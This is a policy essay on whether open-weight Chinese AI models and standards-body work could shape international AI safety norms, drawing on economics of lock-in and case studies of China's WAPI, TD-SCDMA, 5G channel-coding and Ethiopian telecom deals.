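# Whether Free AI Models and Standards Bodies Will Set the World's AI Safety Norms

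## How a technical rule becomes an international norm

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an AI model close to the best American ones, as a free download. That same month, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body that China created to share AI with developing countries and work on common rules for it. Several analysts linked the two events. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that the wide following of free Chinese models strengthens China's bid to write the rules for AI, and that the bid would get little attention without them.

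Chinese engineers and officials have taken a growing share of the seats on the committees that write technical standards, and Chinese firms have built telecom networks abroad with state credit. Many analysts expected both to give China lasting influence, and they now expect AI to repeat the pattern. Whether it will depends on how one party's rule becomes one that others follow, a process that economists and engineers studied long before AI.

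### Norms, tests and standards

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people must test an AI system, which risks count and what result is acceptable. It need not be law. For example, most parents expect a small child to ride in a child seat even on a private road, where the law may not require one. A safety evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or will do, that could cause harm. It is like a crash test, where engineers drive a car into a barrier and measure what happens to the dummy. Somebody still has to decide which measurements are good enough to sell the car, and that decision becomes a norm once most people share it.

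Standards are more definite than norms because they are written down. A formal standard is a specification that a standards body adopts under its voting or consensus rules, such as the dimensions that let shipping containers stack on any ship. A de facto standard prevails because most people use it. *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, part of the World Bank's 2025 development report, gives Microsoft Word's file format as the example. A specification can move from one category to the other. PDF began as the software company Adobe's own format and became a formal standard when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it.

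An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights are the numbers it learns during training. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and users pay to send it requests.

### Who writes standards, and why people follow them

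Governments vote at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecom and digital technology. At ISO and its sister organization for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each country votes through one national standards body; China's is the Standardization Administration of China. In other organizations, companies and individual experts decide among themselves. These include the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), where company engineers agree on specifications for mobile networks, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's protocols.

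The standards bodies all work in much the same way. Experts bring proposals, argue over them, compromise, and then vote or declare consensus, which takes from eighteen months to three years or longer. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, conclude that this procedure makes a committee hard to capture. A company that wants a bad standard must get it past the other experts and then persuade the industry to use it, since most international standards are voluntary. Sheehan and Feldgoise rate the ITU's standards arm lowest. Firms complain that politics drives its decisions, and many no longer take part or follow its standards.

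A voluntary standard can still end up binding people, and it does so by several routes:

- Law. A legislature or regulator writes the standard into a rule, as the European Union and China sometimes do.
- Contracts and purchasing. A standard binds whoever signs a contract that includes it, so a big enough buyer can impose one. In March 1982 the US Defense Department made TCP/IP, the set of protocols that now carries the internet, its standard for military communications, and it set January 1, 1983 as the day when any computer on the network without TCP/IP would lose its connection.
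- Trade rules. A World Trade Organization agreement requires members to use international standards in place of domestic ones when a standard decides which products may enter the market. Sheehan and Feldgoise point to a loophole: China can pass a domestic standard through the ITU and then demand it of foreign companies at home as an "international" one.
- Patents. If a standard cannot be implemented without a company's patented invention, every implementer usually owes that company royalties. The company gains an income and a head start, which is why firms fight over the wording.
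- Compatibility. Nobody forces a shipping line to use standard containers, but a container of another size will not fit the cranes.

Unlike purchasing, law and trade rules, compatibility can spread a technical rule without government action. Most of the classic economics of standards is about compatibility.

### Network effects, path dependence and lock-in

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the example of the telephone, which is of little use to its only owner. The paper also describes an indirect effect, in which a popular computer attracts more software, so its buyers benefit from one another even if they never communicate.

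In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer values a product at r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer with no other users, and v(y) is the extra worth that comes from the y people the buyer expects to use it. The extra worth grows with y, but by less for each added user. The buyer picks the brand with the largest r + v(y) − p, where p is the price. Since r is the same for every brand, the choice depends only on v(y) − p, and a brand that people expect to be popular can charge more and still win. If buyers believe that one seller will dominate, it may therefore dominate for that reason alone. When brands are compatible, y counts the users of all of them, so none has an edge from its number of users. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to want it.

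An outcome is path-dependent when early events, including accidents, shape it long after the causes of those events have gone. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Its layout emerged from attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to keep the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 such machines in the United States, and better designs soon removed the reason for the layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry had settled on it.

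David names three conditions that together produced this. The machine's layout had to match the one the typist knew (technical interrelatedness). The whole system became cheaper for everyone as more people learned one layout (economies of scale). Typists could not easily unlearn what they knew (near-irreversible investment). Makers of rival typewriters could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. The result is lock-in, in which switching costs more than it is worth, even if a better option exists.

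Arthur (1989) gave the idea a general form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Puffert gives a simple numerical version in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field. Some adopters get 10 points from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the rest get the reverse. Each technology gains a point for every ten people who have already adopted it. Adopters arrive in random order, so the early shares drift. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B get more points from A, so everyone picks A from then on.

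In another version, the option that wins is worse for everyone. A starts at 10 points and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. With ninety adopters, B would be worth 31 points and A only 19, but no newcomer has a reason to choose B first.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed how often this happens. They found that claims for a rival keyboard's superiority rested on dubious experiments, and put its real advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. They also argued that the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first to win early adopters, then earn the money back later. Puffert answers that when people choose a technology, they often cannot tell which one will turn out better. For AI, the pricing tactic matters more than the keyboards. Giving away a model's weights is selling below cost, but the supplier cannot later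 raise the price of a file people already have, so it has to earn the money back on something else, such as cloud hosting or the next model.

### When the standard is a test

All of these examples concern things that must fit together. The World Bank distinguishes such compatibility standards from measurement standards, which it compares to a ruler, and quality standards, which it compares to a mark on the ruler. In these terms, an AI safety evaluation is a measurement standard and a safety threshold is a quality standard. StandICT's *Role of Standards in ICT*, a set of training slides, lists network effects and lock-in under compatibility standards. For minimum quality and safety standards, it lists the benefit of avoiding adverse selection, in which bad products drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart.

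Brazil and Kenya could use different questions and pass marks to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and each would still get an answer, whereas if they chose different telephone protocols, calls between them would fail.

The same is true of a real threshold, in the Chinese security requirement TC260-003. According to Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, it makes developers sample 4,000 items from any source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. Another government could sample 1,000 items, set the limit at 1 percent or define bad content differently, and a model that met the Chinese rule would run there equally well. The benefit of using the same threshold as others, v(y) in Katz and Shapiro's terms, is therefore close to zero.

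Using a common safety test has some benefits. Scores are easier to compare, and a developer would rather go through one procedure than forty. A ministry with a small staff saves work by copying an existing rule, but it can copy from Brussels as easily as from Beijing, and it can amend the copy the next year. A safety test therefore spreads mostly through laws, purchases and persuasion, and a supplier's market share matters only as far as it influences one of those.

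### The claim in four links

The expectation that China will set AI safety norms combines claims that people usually run together:

1. A country that takes part heavily in standards bodies shapes the text of standards.
2. Free or cheap technology wins adopters.
3. Adopters become dependent on the supplier.
4. Dependent adopters accept the supplier's rules.

Participation can work without the other three, because a committee may adopt a text regardless of who sells the most equipment. Those three depend on each other, so if any one is weak, the route through free models fails.

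*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) gives the fullest version of that route. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks free weights now do what subsidized network equipment once did. They give a supplier a way into a country, and the supplier then sells the chips, cloud services and training that surround the model. In Sharma's account, the country becomes dependent because it relies on the supplier for the next release, which it does not yet have. Sharma is writing about leverage in general, so applying the argument to safety rules takes a further step.

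*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that use free Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". That is an academic's forecast, and Chinese officials describe the same models differently. At a UN summit in Geneva, they presented open models as a development tool for poorer countries, according to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026).

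*China's AI Gambit* includes a proposal by the robotics researcher Liu that China spend less effort competing inside ISO and more exporting products with its standards built in, so that adopting the product means adopting the standard. The proposal is modeled on TCP/IP, which spread because the US Defense Department set a deadline for adopting it, its code was free, and American engineers sat on the internet's standards committees. TCP/IP is a good precedent for compatibility standards. But Liu wants to spread "interface protocols, model formats and evaluation metrics", and only the first two have to match for products to work together.

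Wong and Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute discuss standards committees as well as products. They report that China filed 505 proposals with ISO and the IEC in 2025, many of them related to AI and the internet, though they acknowledge that observers disagree about whether such numbers reflect skill or padding. They give most weight to infrastructure. A ministry may adopt Chinese-style rules out of convenience when Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, supplied its data center and Chinese consultants are advising it.

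Skeptics mostly dispute that adopting a model leads to depending on it. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, warns against treating the use of a Chinese model as a decision to side with China. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a multilingual language model, built it on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work because Gemma needed less computing power and could run on phones. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, a start-up founder who writes as bturtel goes further, arguing that "Lock-in doesn't exist here" because models take instructions in ordinary language, so replacing one can mean changing a single setting in the code.

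That is true of a program that sends requests to a hosted model, but less true of a team that has spent months training a model further on its own data. That training is the closest equivalent in AI to a typist's memory of the keys. Sharma concedes that dependence is shallow today, but suggests watching whether modified models, software tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than adopters can move away, which restates David's third condition.

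Download counts do not show who relies on a model, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) urges governments to look at real deployment before acting. Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees a rare chance for China to make the world dependent on its technology, but wants to see a broader range of countries join WAICO before believing that it has traction.

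Sheehan and Feldgoise doubt that China often exerts undue influence in standards bodies, or that its companies often use standards to lock countries in. Fifteen American organizations, most of them industry associations, answered a US government inquiry about Chinese conduct in standards bodies. One described a case of undue influence and two more said the problem existed, though fear of a backlash in China may have kept others quiet. Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked for countries that Chinese companies had locked in through standards, and found only a handful of cases, all involving railways. They write that such cases could be rare or could have gone unpublicized.

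## China's own wireless standards and the 5G coding decision

Since the late 1990s, Chinese companies and ministries have promoted three wireless technologies for worldwide use. The two that received the most support from the Chinese state failed. Other countries voted down one, a Wi-Fi security scheme, and left the other, a 3G phone system, almost entirely to China. They adopted the third, an error-correcting code that every 5G phone now contains.

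### WAPI, a Wi-Fi standard for one country

In 2001, researchers broke the scheme that Wi-Fi networks used to check who could join and to encrypt traffic. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the US-based association that writes the Wi-Fi specifications, started work on a replacement, 802.11i. China wrote its own, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI). In 2003 the Chinese government ordered that Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country use WAPI, with a final deadline of June 1, 2004. It disclosed the encryption method only to a small group of Chinese companies. To sell laptops with Wi-Fi in China, foreign manufacturers would have had to go through one of these companies, some of which were their competitors.

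The United States treated the mandate as a trade barrier. In March 2004 three cabinet-level officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to Beijing to object, and Intel said it would not meet the deadline. At trade talks in Washington that April, China agreed to postpone the mandate indefinitely. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* attributes the retreat to foreign protests.

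China then took WAPI to ISO, whose approval would have made a domestic mandate much harder to attack under trade rules. An earlier Chinese submission had come off ISO's fast track over a procedural issue, and the dispute became heated. When the ballot closed on March 8, 2006, WAPI had 8 votes and 802.11i had 24, according to CERNET, China's education and research network. China Economic Review reported that 25 members voted on WAPI, so it won about a third of the votes, short of the two thirds ISO requires. Fierce Network put support for 802.11i at 86 percent and reported that most members trusted the IEEE, while China had developed WAPI in a closed process and made it incompatible with 802.11i.

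The Chinese group behind WAPI accused its opponents of breaking ISO's ethical rules, claimed that 802.11i had hundreds of loopholes, and said it would appeal. InformationWeek reported that the IEEE offered to work on integrating WAPI with the existing standards. China preferred a standard of its own, and more than two years after the ballot it was still asking for one in the China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), a paper for an ISO committee.

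It hardly mattered whether WAPI was more secure than 802.11i. Wi-Fi is useful because a laptop bought in Toronto works in a hotel in Jakarta, and a laptop that supported only WAPI could not have connected securely in either city. From 2009, Chinese regulators made manufacturers add WAPI as a second option on phones with Wi-Fi sold in China, but no other country had a reason to do the same.

### TD-SCDMA, accepted by the ITU and used at home

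Unlike WAPI, China's 3G mobile system became a formal standard, but that helped little. In 2000 the ITU accepted TD-SCDMA, which state-owned Datang had developed with the German company Siemens, as a 3G technology. FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected*, a trade press item on the WAPI vote, described both projects as efforts to reduce China's reliance on foreign technology and strengthen its own companies.

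The ITU approved TD-SCDMA as one of several 3G radio technologies and left each operator to choose among them. Most of the world chose WCDMA, which grew out of European and Japanese work, or the American CDMA2000.

China waited until January 2009 to license 3G, then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and WCDMA and CDMA2000 to the two smaller ones. By then operators in Japan and Europe had been running WCDMA for years, and chip and phone makers had spread their development costs over customers on several continents. A TD-SCDMA phone maker could sell to only one operator in one country. TD-SCDMA had an enormous number of users, but they could not use their 3G service abroad.

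Apple began selling the iPhone in China in 2009 through China Unicom, which used the WCDMA standard. China Mobile had several times as many customers but used China's own 3G standard, and it did not get the iPhone until January 2014, when it was already building its 4G network. As in Katz and Shapiro's model, phone makers decided which standards to support by how many users they expected, and few expected the Chinese standard to have any outside China.

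The state could order an operator to build the network and could fund it, but it had no such power over operators elsewhere, whose orders would have brought cheaper phones, export sales and foreign royalties. Some of the spending was useful later. TD-SCDMA phones and base stations take turns on the same frequencies instead of using separate ones, and Chinese engineers who had learned to run such a network worked on the 4G and 5G systems that also work this way. Those systems succeeded abroad because foreign companies had helped write their standards.

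### What a channel code does

Radio noise corrupts some of the bits a phone sends. A channel code adds extra bits, calculated from the message, that let the receiver find and repair the errors. A crude code sends every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority value, but this triples the traffic. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate below which a good enough code can make errors as rare as desired, but his proof did not show how to build such codes. 3G and 4G phones used turbo codes, which come close to capacity, but 5G was supposed to reach 20 gigabits per second, and many engineers doubted that turbo decoders could keep up.

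Robert Gallager developed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes at MIT in the early 1960s. A parity check is a rule that a small set of the transmitted bits must add up to an even number, and the sender chooses the extra bits so that every rule holds. The receiver starts with a guess at each bit and a measure of how reliable the guess is. If a check covers six bits and five of them are nearly certain, the receiver can infer the sixth. That bit also appears in other checks, where it helps the receiver infer other bits, and the process repeats for several rounds. Since each check involves only a few bits, a chip can process many checks at the same time, which makes LDPC codes well suited to long blocks of data at high speed.

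Erdal Arıkan, a professor at Bilkent University in Turkey, published polar codes in 2009. Suppose a channel loses half the bits sent over it, and the message has two bits, a and b. The sender transmits a+b (0 if the two are equal, 1 if they differ) and then b. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out a, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. Once it knows a, it can get b from either transmission, so it succeeds three quarters of the time. The average is still one half, but the first position is now worse and the second better. Repeating the step with four bits gives chances of about 6, 44, 56 and 94 percent. After many rounds, nearly every position is either almost sure to get through or almost sure to fail. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with a fixed value the receiver already knows.

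Arıkan proved that this method reaches Shannon's limit, but *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025) points out that the proof holds only as blocks become very long. At the lengths that phones use, polar codes at first did much worse than turbo or LDPC codes, according to UC San Diego. The basic decoder settles the bits one at a time, so one early mistake can ruin the rest. Two UC San Diego researchers, Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy, improved it by keeping a list of candidate messages and picking among them at the end. *Parity-Check Polar Coding for 5G and Beyond* (2018) reports that, with this improvement, polar codes beat LDPC and turbo codes by up to 1 decibel on blocks of fewer than 1,000 bits. A 1-decibel gain gives the same reliability with about a fifth less transmitting power.

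The technology that the press would soon call Chinese came from a Turkish university and a Californian one. The Chinese contribution was engineering and advocacy. TelecomLead's *Huawei presents award to 5G innovator Erdal Arikan* reports Arıkan as saying that polar codes would not have become a standard in under ten years without Huawei's "vision and technical contributions".

### Gothenburg, Lisbon and Reno

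3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, had to make the choice. Companies and research institutes join it through regional standards organizations, and its working groups are supposed to decide by consensus. Under 3GPP's current procedures, the chair can call a vote if the group can't reach consensus, and a proposal then needs 71 percent of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The chair must put each issue as a yes-or-no question, so a group choosing between A and B votes on A first, and votes on B only if A fails.

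Each member has one vote, but a large company can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries and the regional organizations. The procedures therefore cap a corporate group at 16 votes per ballot. Members gain the right to vote by attending meetings and lose it by missing them, and each can carry proxies for up to five others. Under the 71 percent rule, any camp with 30 percent of the votes can block a proposal, and no camp can pass one without support from most of the others.

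The group responsible for the radio link took three meetings to decide, and its decision covered only enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB), the fast data service that ordinary phones use. At Gothenburg in August 2016, Qualcomm, the American chip designer, led a large group that wanted LDPC codes for the data channel, which carries the user's traffic. Samsung, Nokia and Intel signed its paper, as did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. China Mobile and China Unicom signed Huawei's paper for polar codes, but so did Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. Ericsson, LG and others wanted to keep turbo codes for slower traffic. Nationality did not predict a company's side very well. In notes reproduced in 3GPP's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), the chairman asked companies to concentrate on the remaining details of LDPC "in view of the situation in this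 meeting".

Two days before the Lisbon meeting in October, Huawei (2016) announced that polar codes had reached 27 gigabits per second in a field trial and could serve every kind of 5G use. But in 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), Ericsson, LG, Orange, NEC, Sony and others warned of "significant risk" because nobody had yet put polar codes into a commercial product. According to TechNode (2018), only Huawei chose polar codes by themselves in the first round on the data channel. Most Chinese manufacturers backed LDPC for long blocks and polar codes for short ones. At around three in the morning, the group agreed on LDPC for long blocks and postponed the decisions on short blocks and the control channel.

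In November, delegates meeting in Reno, Nevada, chose LDPC for short data blocks as well, and polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a phone when and on which frequencies to send or listen. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by Signals Research Group, whose analysts were there, called it "an agreement of sorts". The decision was a triumph in China, where Caixin's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) called it a major advance toward Beijing's goal of a more active part in global standards.

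There was a good technical case for the split, because LDPC is fast on long blocks, polar codes perform well on short ones, and control messages are short. But the technical case alone does not explain why LDPC was also chosen for short data blocks, where supporters of polar codes had claimed an advantage. Using one code for all data meant one fewer decoder on the data path, and getting the control channel was enough for Huawei's camp to accept the deal. The voting rule made a compromise likely, because either side could probably have blocked the other, and a deadlock would have delayed everybody's 5G products.

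### The dispute over Lenovo's votes

In May 2018 the record of these meetings caused a scandal in China. Soon after the United States cut off the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from American parts, a post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu reported that Lenovo, the Chinese computer company, had supported Qualcomm's code over Huawei's. Commentators accused Lenovo of selling out the country. Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, who had left daily management in 2011, answered in an open letter.

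Lenovo supported LDPC for the data channel in October 2016 and polar codes for the control channel in November. Huang Ying, a Lenovo vice president, said that many other Chinese and foreign companies had also backed LDPC and that the debates were mainly technical. According to China Policy's *global 5G standards*, 3GPP's public record and a Chinese industry official who attended the meetings support Huang's account. Huawei had thanked Lenovo for its support.

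Liu's defense shows that at least one company, Lenovo, voted partly for national reasons. Caixin's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) reports that Lenovo chose polar codes on two principles, protecting the company's interests and safeguarding national and industrial development. The letter itself, in TechNode's translation, says that Lenovo considered the country's overall industrial cooperation and chose a code for which it had "built up very little technical support". Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants at two telecom standards meetings were told to vote for Huawei's proposal, and they call this a blatant violation of the rules.

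That sort of pressure could shift votes, but it could not produce 71 percent, because Chinese companies were a minority in the group and the European operators that backed polar codes were under no obligation to Beijing. Pressure also did not win Huawei the data channel, which mattered more to it. Some in China thought Lenovo should not have felt any pressure. China Daily's *Normal for firms to vote for technical standards* (2018) reprinted a comment in which *Beijing News* argued that the discussions had been purely technical.

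### What the seat at the table was worth

Chinese companies' participation can be measured by papers submitted, posts held and patents declared. Huawei now leads in papers and patents. The data company LexisNexis (2026) ranks it ahead of Qualcomm, Samsung and Ericsson in 5G patents. According to MLex (2026), a news service under the same owner, Huawei has the most granted patent families declared to 5G (a family is one invention patented in several countries) and the most substantive technical submissions to 3GPP. Chinese and South Korean companies lead in 5G patent declarations, whereas American and European companies dominated 4G, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *New data from IPlytics and Tech+IP Advisory LLC*.

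Leadership posts seem to have mattered less. A December 2016 document list (3GPP, 2016) shows that the overall chair for radio standards came from Qualcomm, and the chairs of two of its working groups came from the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO and from Intel. The DOCOMO chairman had presided over the coding decision the month before. 3GPP also limits what a company can gain from these posts, since a chair and vice chairs should come from different regions and corporate groups if other candidates exist.

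Every 5G phone has to decode the control channel, so its maker needs a license to the patents on that part of the specification, whoever owns them. Such patents are called standard-essential. Their owner can charge royalties, but normally promises in advance to license them to any maker on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

In 2024 Huawei earned about $630 million from patent licenses, about 0.5 percent of its turnover. Qualcomm's licensing division took in about $5.6 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, nearly nine times as much, and supplied close to 30 percent of the company's profit, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* (2026). Both figures cover more than 5G. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's lower prices. It capped its royalty at $2.50 per 5G phone, which ABI Research's *What’s Huawei’s New Patent Strategy?*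 describes as lower than the rates of Qualcomm, Nokia and Ericsson. Although Huawei tops the patent table, by its own account it has paid nearly three times as much in royalties over the years as it has received.

The tables suggest far more income than companies receive, mostly because companies declare their own patents. The European standards organization ETSI requires its 3GPP members to declare patents that are "potentially essential", as Patently (2026) notes, and nobody has to verify the claims. A company may have trouble enforcing a patent it failed to declare but faces no penalty for declaring too many, so most declare generously. When David Goodman and Robert Myers had the patents declared for 3G examined in 2005, they judged only about a fifth of the families to be essential. The number of granted patent families declared to 5G rose from just over 25,000 in 2021 to more than 57,000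 in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *2026 Global 5G Patent Ranking*. It would be surprising if the number of essential inventions had also doubled.

Rankings also depend on the method. ip fray's *Latest Patently rankings* reports a competing table in which LG passes Samsung in 5G. Ofinno's *What the LexisNexis 5G Patent Quality Rankings Reveal About US Innovation* (2026) finds that American companies do better on measures of quality than on raw counts, though Ofinno is an American patent company with an interest in that conclusion. ip fray endorses none of the rankings and pays more attention to how patent owners do in court, where patents are tested for validity and essentiality.

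Counting papers has similar problems. A count of the coding submissions at the Gothenburg meeting includes all 97 documents, though the meeting got through only 41. The Chinese government also pays companies for each proposal they make to an international standards body. Sheehan and Feldgoise write that this has produced a flood of weak proposals, which committees often dismiss quickly. Practitioners told Clingendael, the Dutch foreign-policy institute, that the volume sometimes slows committees down. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study commissioned by the US Congress, found that China measures success largely by such numbers in its official documents.

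The subsidies do help a company that has something worth proposing. Early drafts often shape the final text, and a good draft takes months of skilled work, so a company with state money starts ahead. Polar codes needed such work, and they have lasted. 3GPP's study of channel coding for 6G starts from LDPC and polar codes, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), a discussion paper whose moderator came from ZTE. Companies have already designed the decoders and trained the engineers, so a new code would have to be much better to displace either one.

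The Mobile Network's *Advancing Innovation with Openness* reports that about a third of Huawei's 2024 licensing revenue came from the United States, although Washington had spent years driving the company's equipment out of American networks. Companies that follow compatibility rules must pay whoever holds the patents, whatever governments think of the holder. Qualcomm collects royalties from Chinese phone makers under the same rules, on a far larger scale. Developers normally don't need to license any invention to meet an AI safety test's pass mark, so a country that wrote one could not expect even that income.

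## Telecom networks on Chinese state credit

Chinese state banks have lent many poor countries money for telecom networks that Huawei or ZTE then built. Ethiopia borrowed the most in Africa. Between 2000 and 2018 it borrowed just over $3.5 billion from China for telecoms, including about $2.7 billion for ZTE's projects, according to *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo, 2021). Sharma uses Ethiopia as a warning to countries now adopting free Chinese AI models, but his account ends with the 2013 contracts.

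### Ethiopia's deal with ZTE

At a China-Africa summit in 2006, ZTE and Ethiopia's state telecom monopoly, now called Ethio Telecom, agreed that ZTE would supply all of the country's telecom equipment for three years. ZTE lent the monopoly about $1.53 billion for the purchases, a supplier's credit financed by the state-owned China Development Bank. AidData, an American research lab that tracks Chinese lending, gives the terms in *Government of Ethiopia secures 4.75-year maturity extension*. Ethiopia paid one percentage point above LIBOR, then the benchmark rate for loans between banks, while ZTE reportedly paid its own bank 1.5 points above LIBOR. If so, ZTE lost money on the loan and had to earn it back on the equipment.

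Ethiopia had little means of checking the price of that equipment. The World Bank found no evidence of a competitive tender, a commercial reason to give one supplier such a large contract, or an effective mechanism to protect Ethiopia on price and quality. According to the technology news site HumanIPO, the monopoly also failed to tell other potential suppliers what financing it required.

Western lenders wanted the government to open the telecom market to private companies, and the Chinese credit came without that condition. Sharma reads the government's choice of Chinese credit as a bid for autonomy. The Economist's *Out of reach*, written about a later Chinese contract, says Ethiopia's authoritarian leaders wanted the economic benefits of modern telecoms but feared what dissidents would do with them. A state monopoly served both purposes. Years later, when the World Bank planned to put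 $200 million into Ethiopian telecoms, it still wanted competition in return, according to ITWeb's *World Bank to invest US$200m in Ethiopia's telecommunications*.

Mobile subscriptions in Ethiopia rose from fewer than 1.2 million in September 2007 to around 17.5 million in 2012. But mobile phones were spreading quickly across the continent, and Ethiopia stayed far behind. The Economist put its mobile penetration at about 25 percent, against an average of 70 percent elsewhere in Africa, and its internet access at 2.5 percent, against 40 percent in neighboring Kenya. ZTE's equipment made the growth possible, but the monopoly that the credit helped preserve probably slowed it.

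Ethiopia is still repaying the loan, which was originally due to end in 2023. The two sides rescheduled it, probably in 2019, and the last payment is now due in June 2028.

### How Ericsson's offer changed ZTE's terms

For the next expansion, in 2013, Ethio Telecom split a $1.6 billion contract evenly between Huawei and ZTE. Each company again lent Ethiopia the money, this time with backing from the Export-Import Bank of China. Sharma sees the split as an attempt to regain bargaining power that Ethiopia had lost to a single supplier, but doubts that Ethiopia gained much, since both companies were Chinese.

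Later events suggest that Ethiopia had more room than that. ZTE refused to replace the old network in the capital, Addis Ababa, unless it received another $150 million. In April 2014 the government ended the agreement and approached Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia did not respond. Ericsson offered to build four of ZTE's six regions for $550 million, on a ten-year loan at 7.5 percent. Ethiopia and Ericsson negotiated better terms, but these were still more expensive than ZTE's, whose rate had started at about 2 percent.

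When ZTE learned of the talks, it agreed to replace the old network at no extra charge. Hours before the Ericsson deal was final, ZTE signed a new agreement for the two remaining regions, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $800 million export seller's credit to ZTE*. ZTE's $800 million loan shrank to $300 million.

Ericsson could take over part of the network ZTE had built in Ethiopia because both companies build to the same international standards, so the same phones work on either one's base stations. ZTE's main hold on Ethiopia was cheap credit, which Ericsson could not match, but Ethiopia still paid more for an alternative. It also kept buying from ZTE. In 2016 Ethio Telecom chose ZTE to build a high-capacity backbone across the west and south of the country, as ZTE (2016) announced.

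### A new operator without a Chinese owner

Ethiopia eventually opened its telecom market to competition, as Western lenders had asked. It planned to sell two licenses to compete with Ethio Telecom, and in May 2021 it awarded one, for 15 years. The IFC (2022), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, which advised on the sale, lists the winning group as Safaricom of Kenya, Vodafone and the development investor CDC of Britain, Vodacom of South Africa and Sumitomo of Japan. The group included no Chinese company, although China had been lending to Ethiopia for fifteen years.

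A World Bank assessment, reported in WeeTracker's *Ethio telecom Vs. Safaricom* (2025), found that Safaricom had significantly lowered data prices and doubled 4G coverage in Ethiopia since 2021. But Safaricom incurred steep financial costs in doing so, which the World Bank blamed on anti-competitive practices by Ethio Telecom. The obstacle to change in Ethiopia was this state-owned operator, regardless of who had made its equipment.

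### What removal costs

The United States feared that China could use Huawei and ZTE equipment to spy on its networks or shut them down. Most of the equipment belonged to small carriers, many of them rural, that had bought it because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, to pay such carriers to remove, replace and dispose of it.

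Congress first provided $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs, so it could at first pay only about 40 percent of them. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, and the FCC set most carriers a deadline of May 8, 2026. By mid-June, carriers had certified that they had removed everything in 53 of 126 projects (42 percent), according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That was up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The projects differ in size, so this does not mean that 42 percent of the equipment had been removed. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, or 30 percent of the expected cost.

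*Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reports that most of the other carriers received extensions and that the FCC granted more in September. *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the FCC also repaid the loan early that month, using money from a spectrum auction that had raised $3.57 billion. Money is no longer the main problem. In their latest updates, 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15 percent a shortage of workers, 15 percent bad weather, and 11 percent delays over permits or access to sites. A ministry that replaced a Chinese AI model would face other difficulties, but it would not need crews to climb towers in winter.

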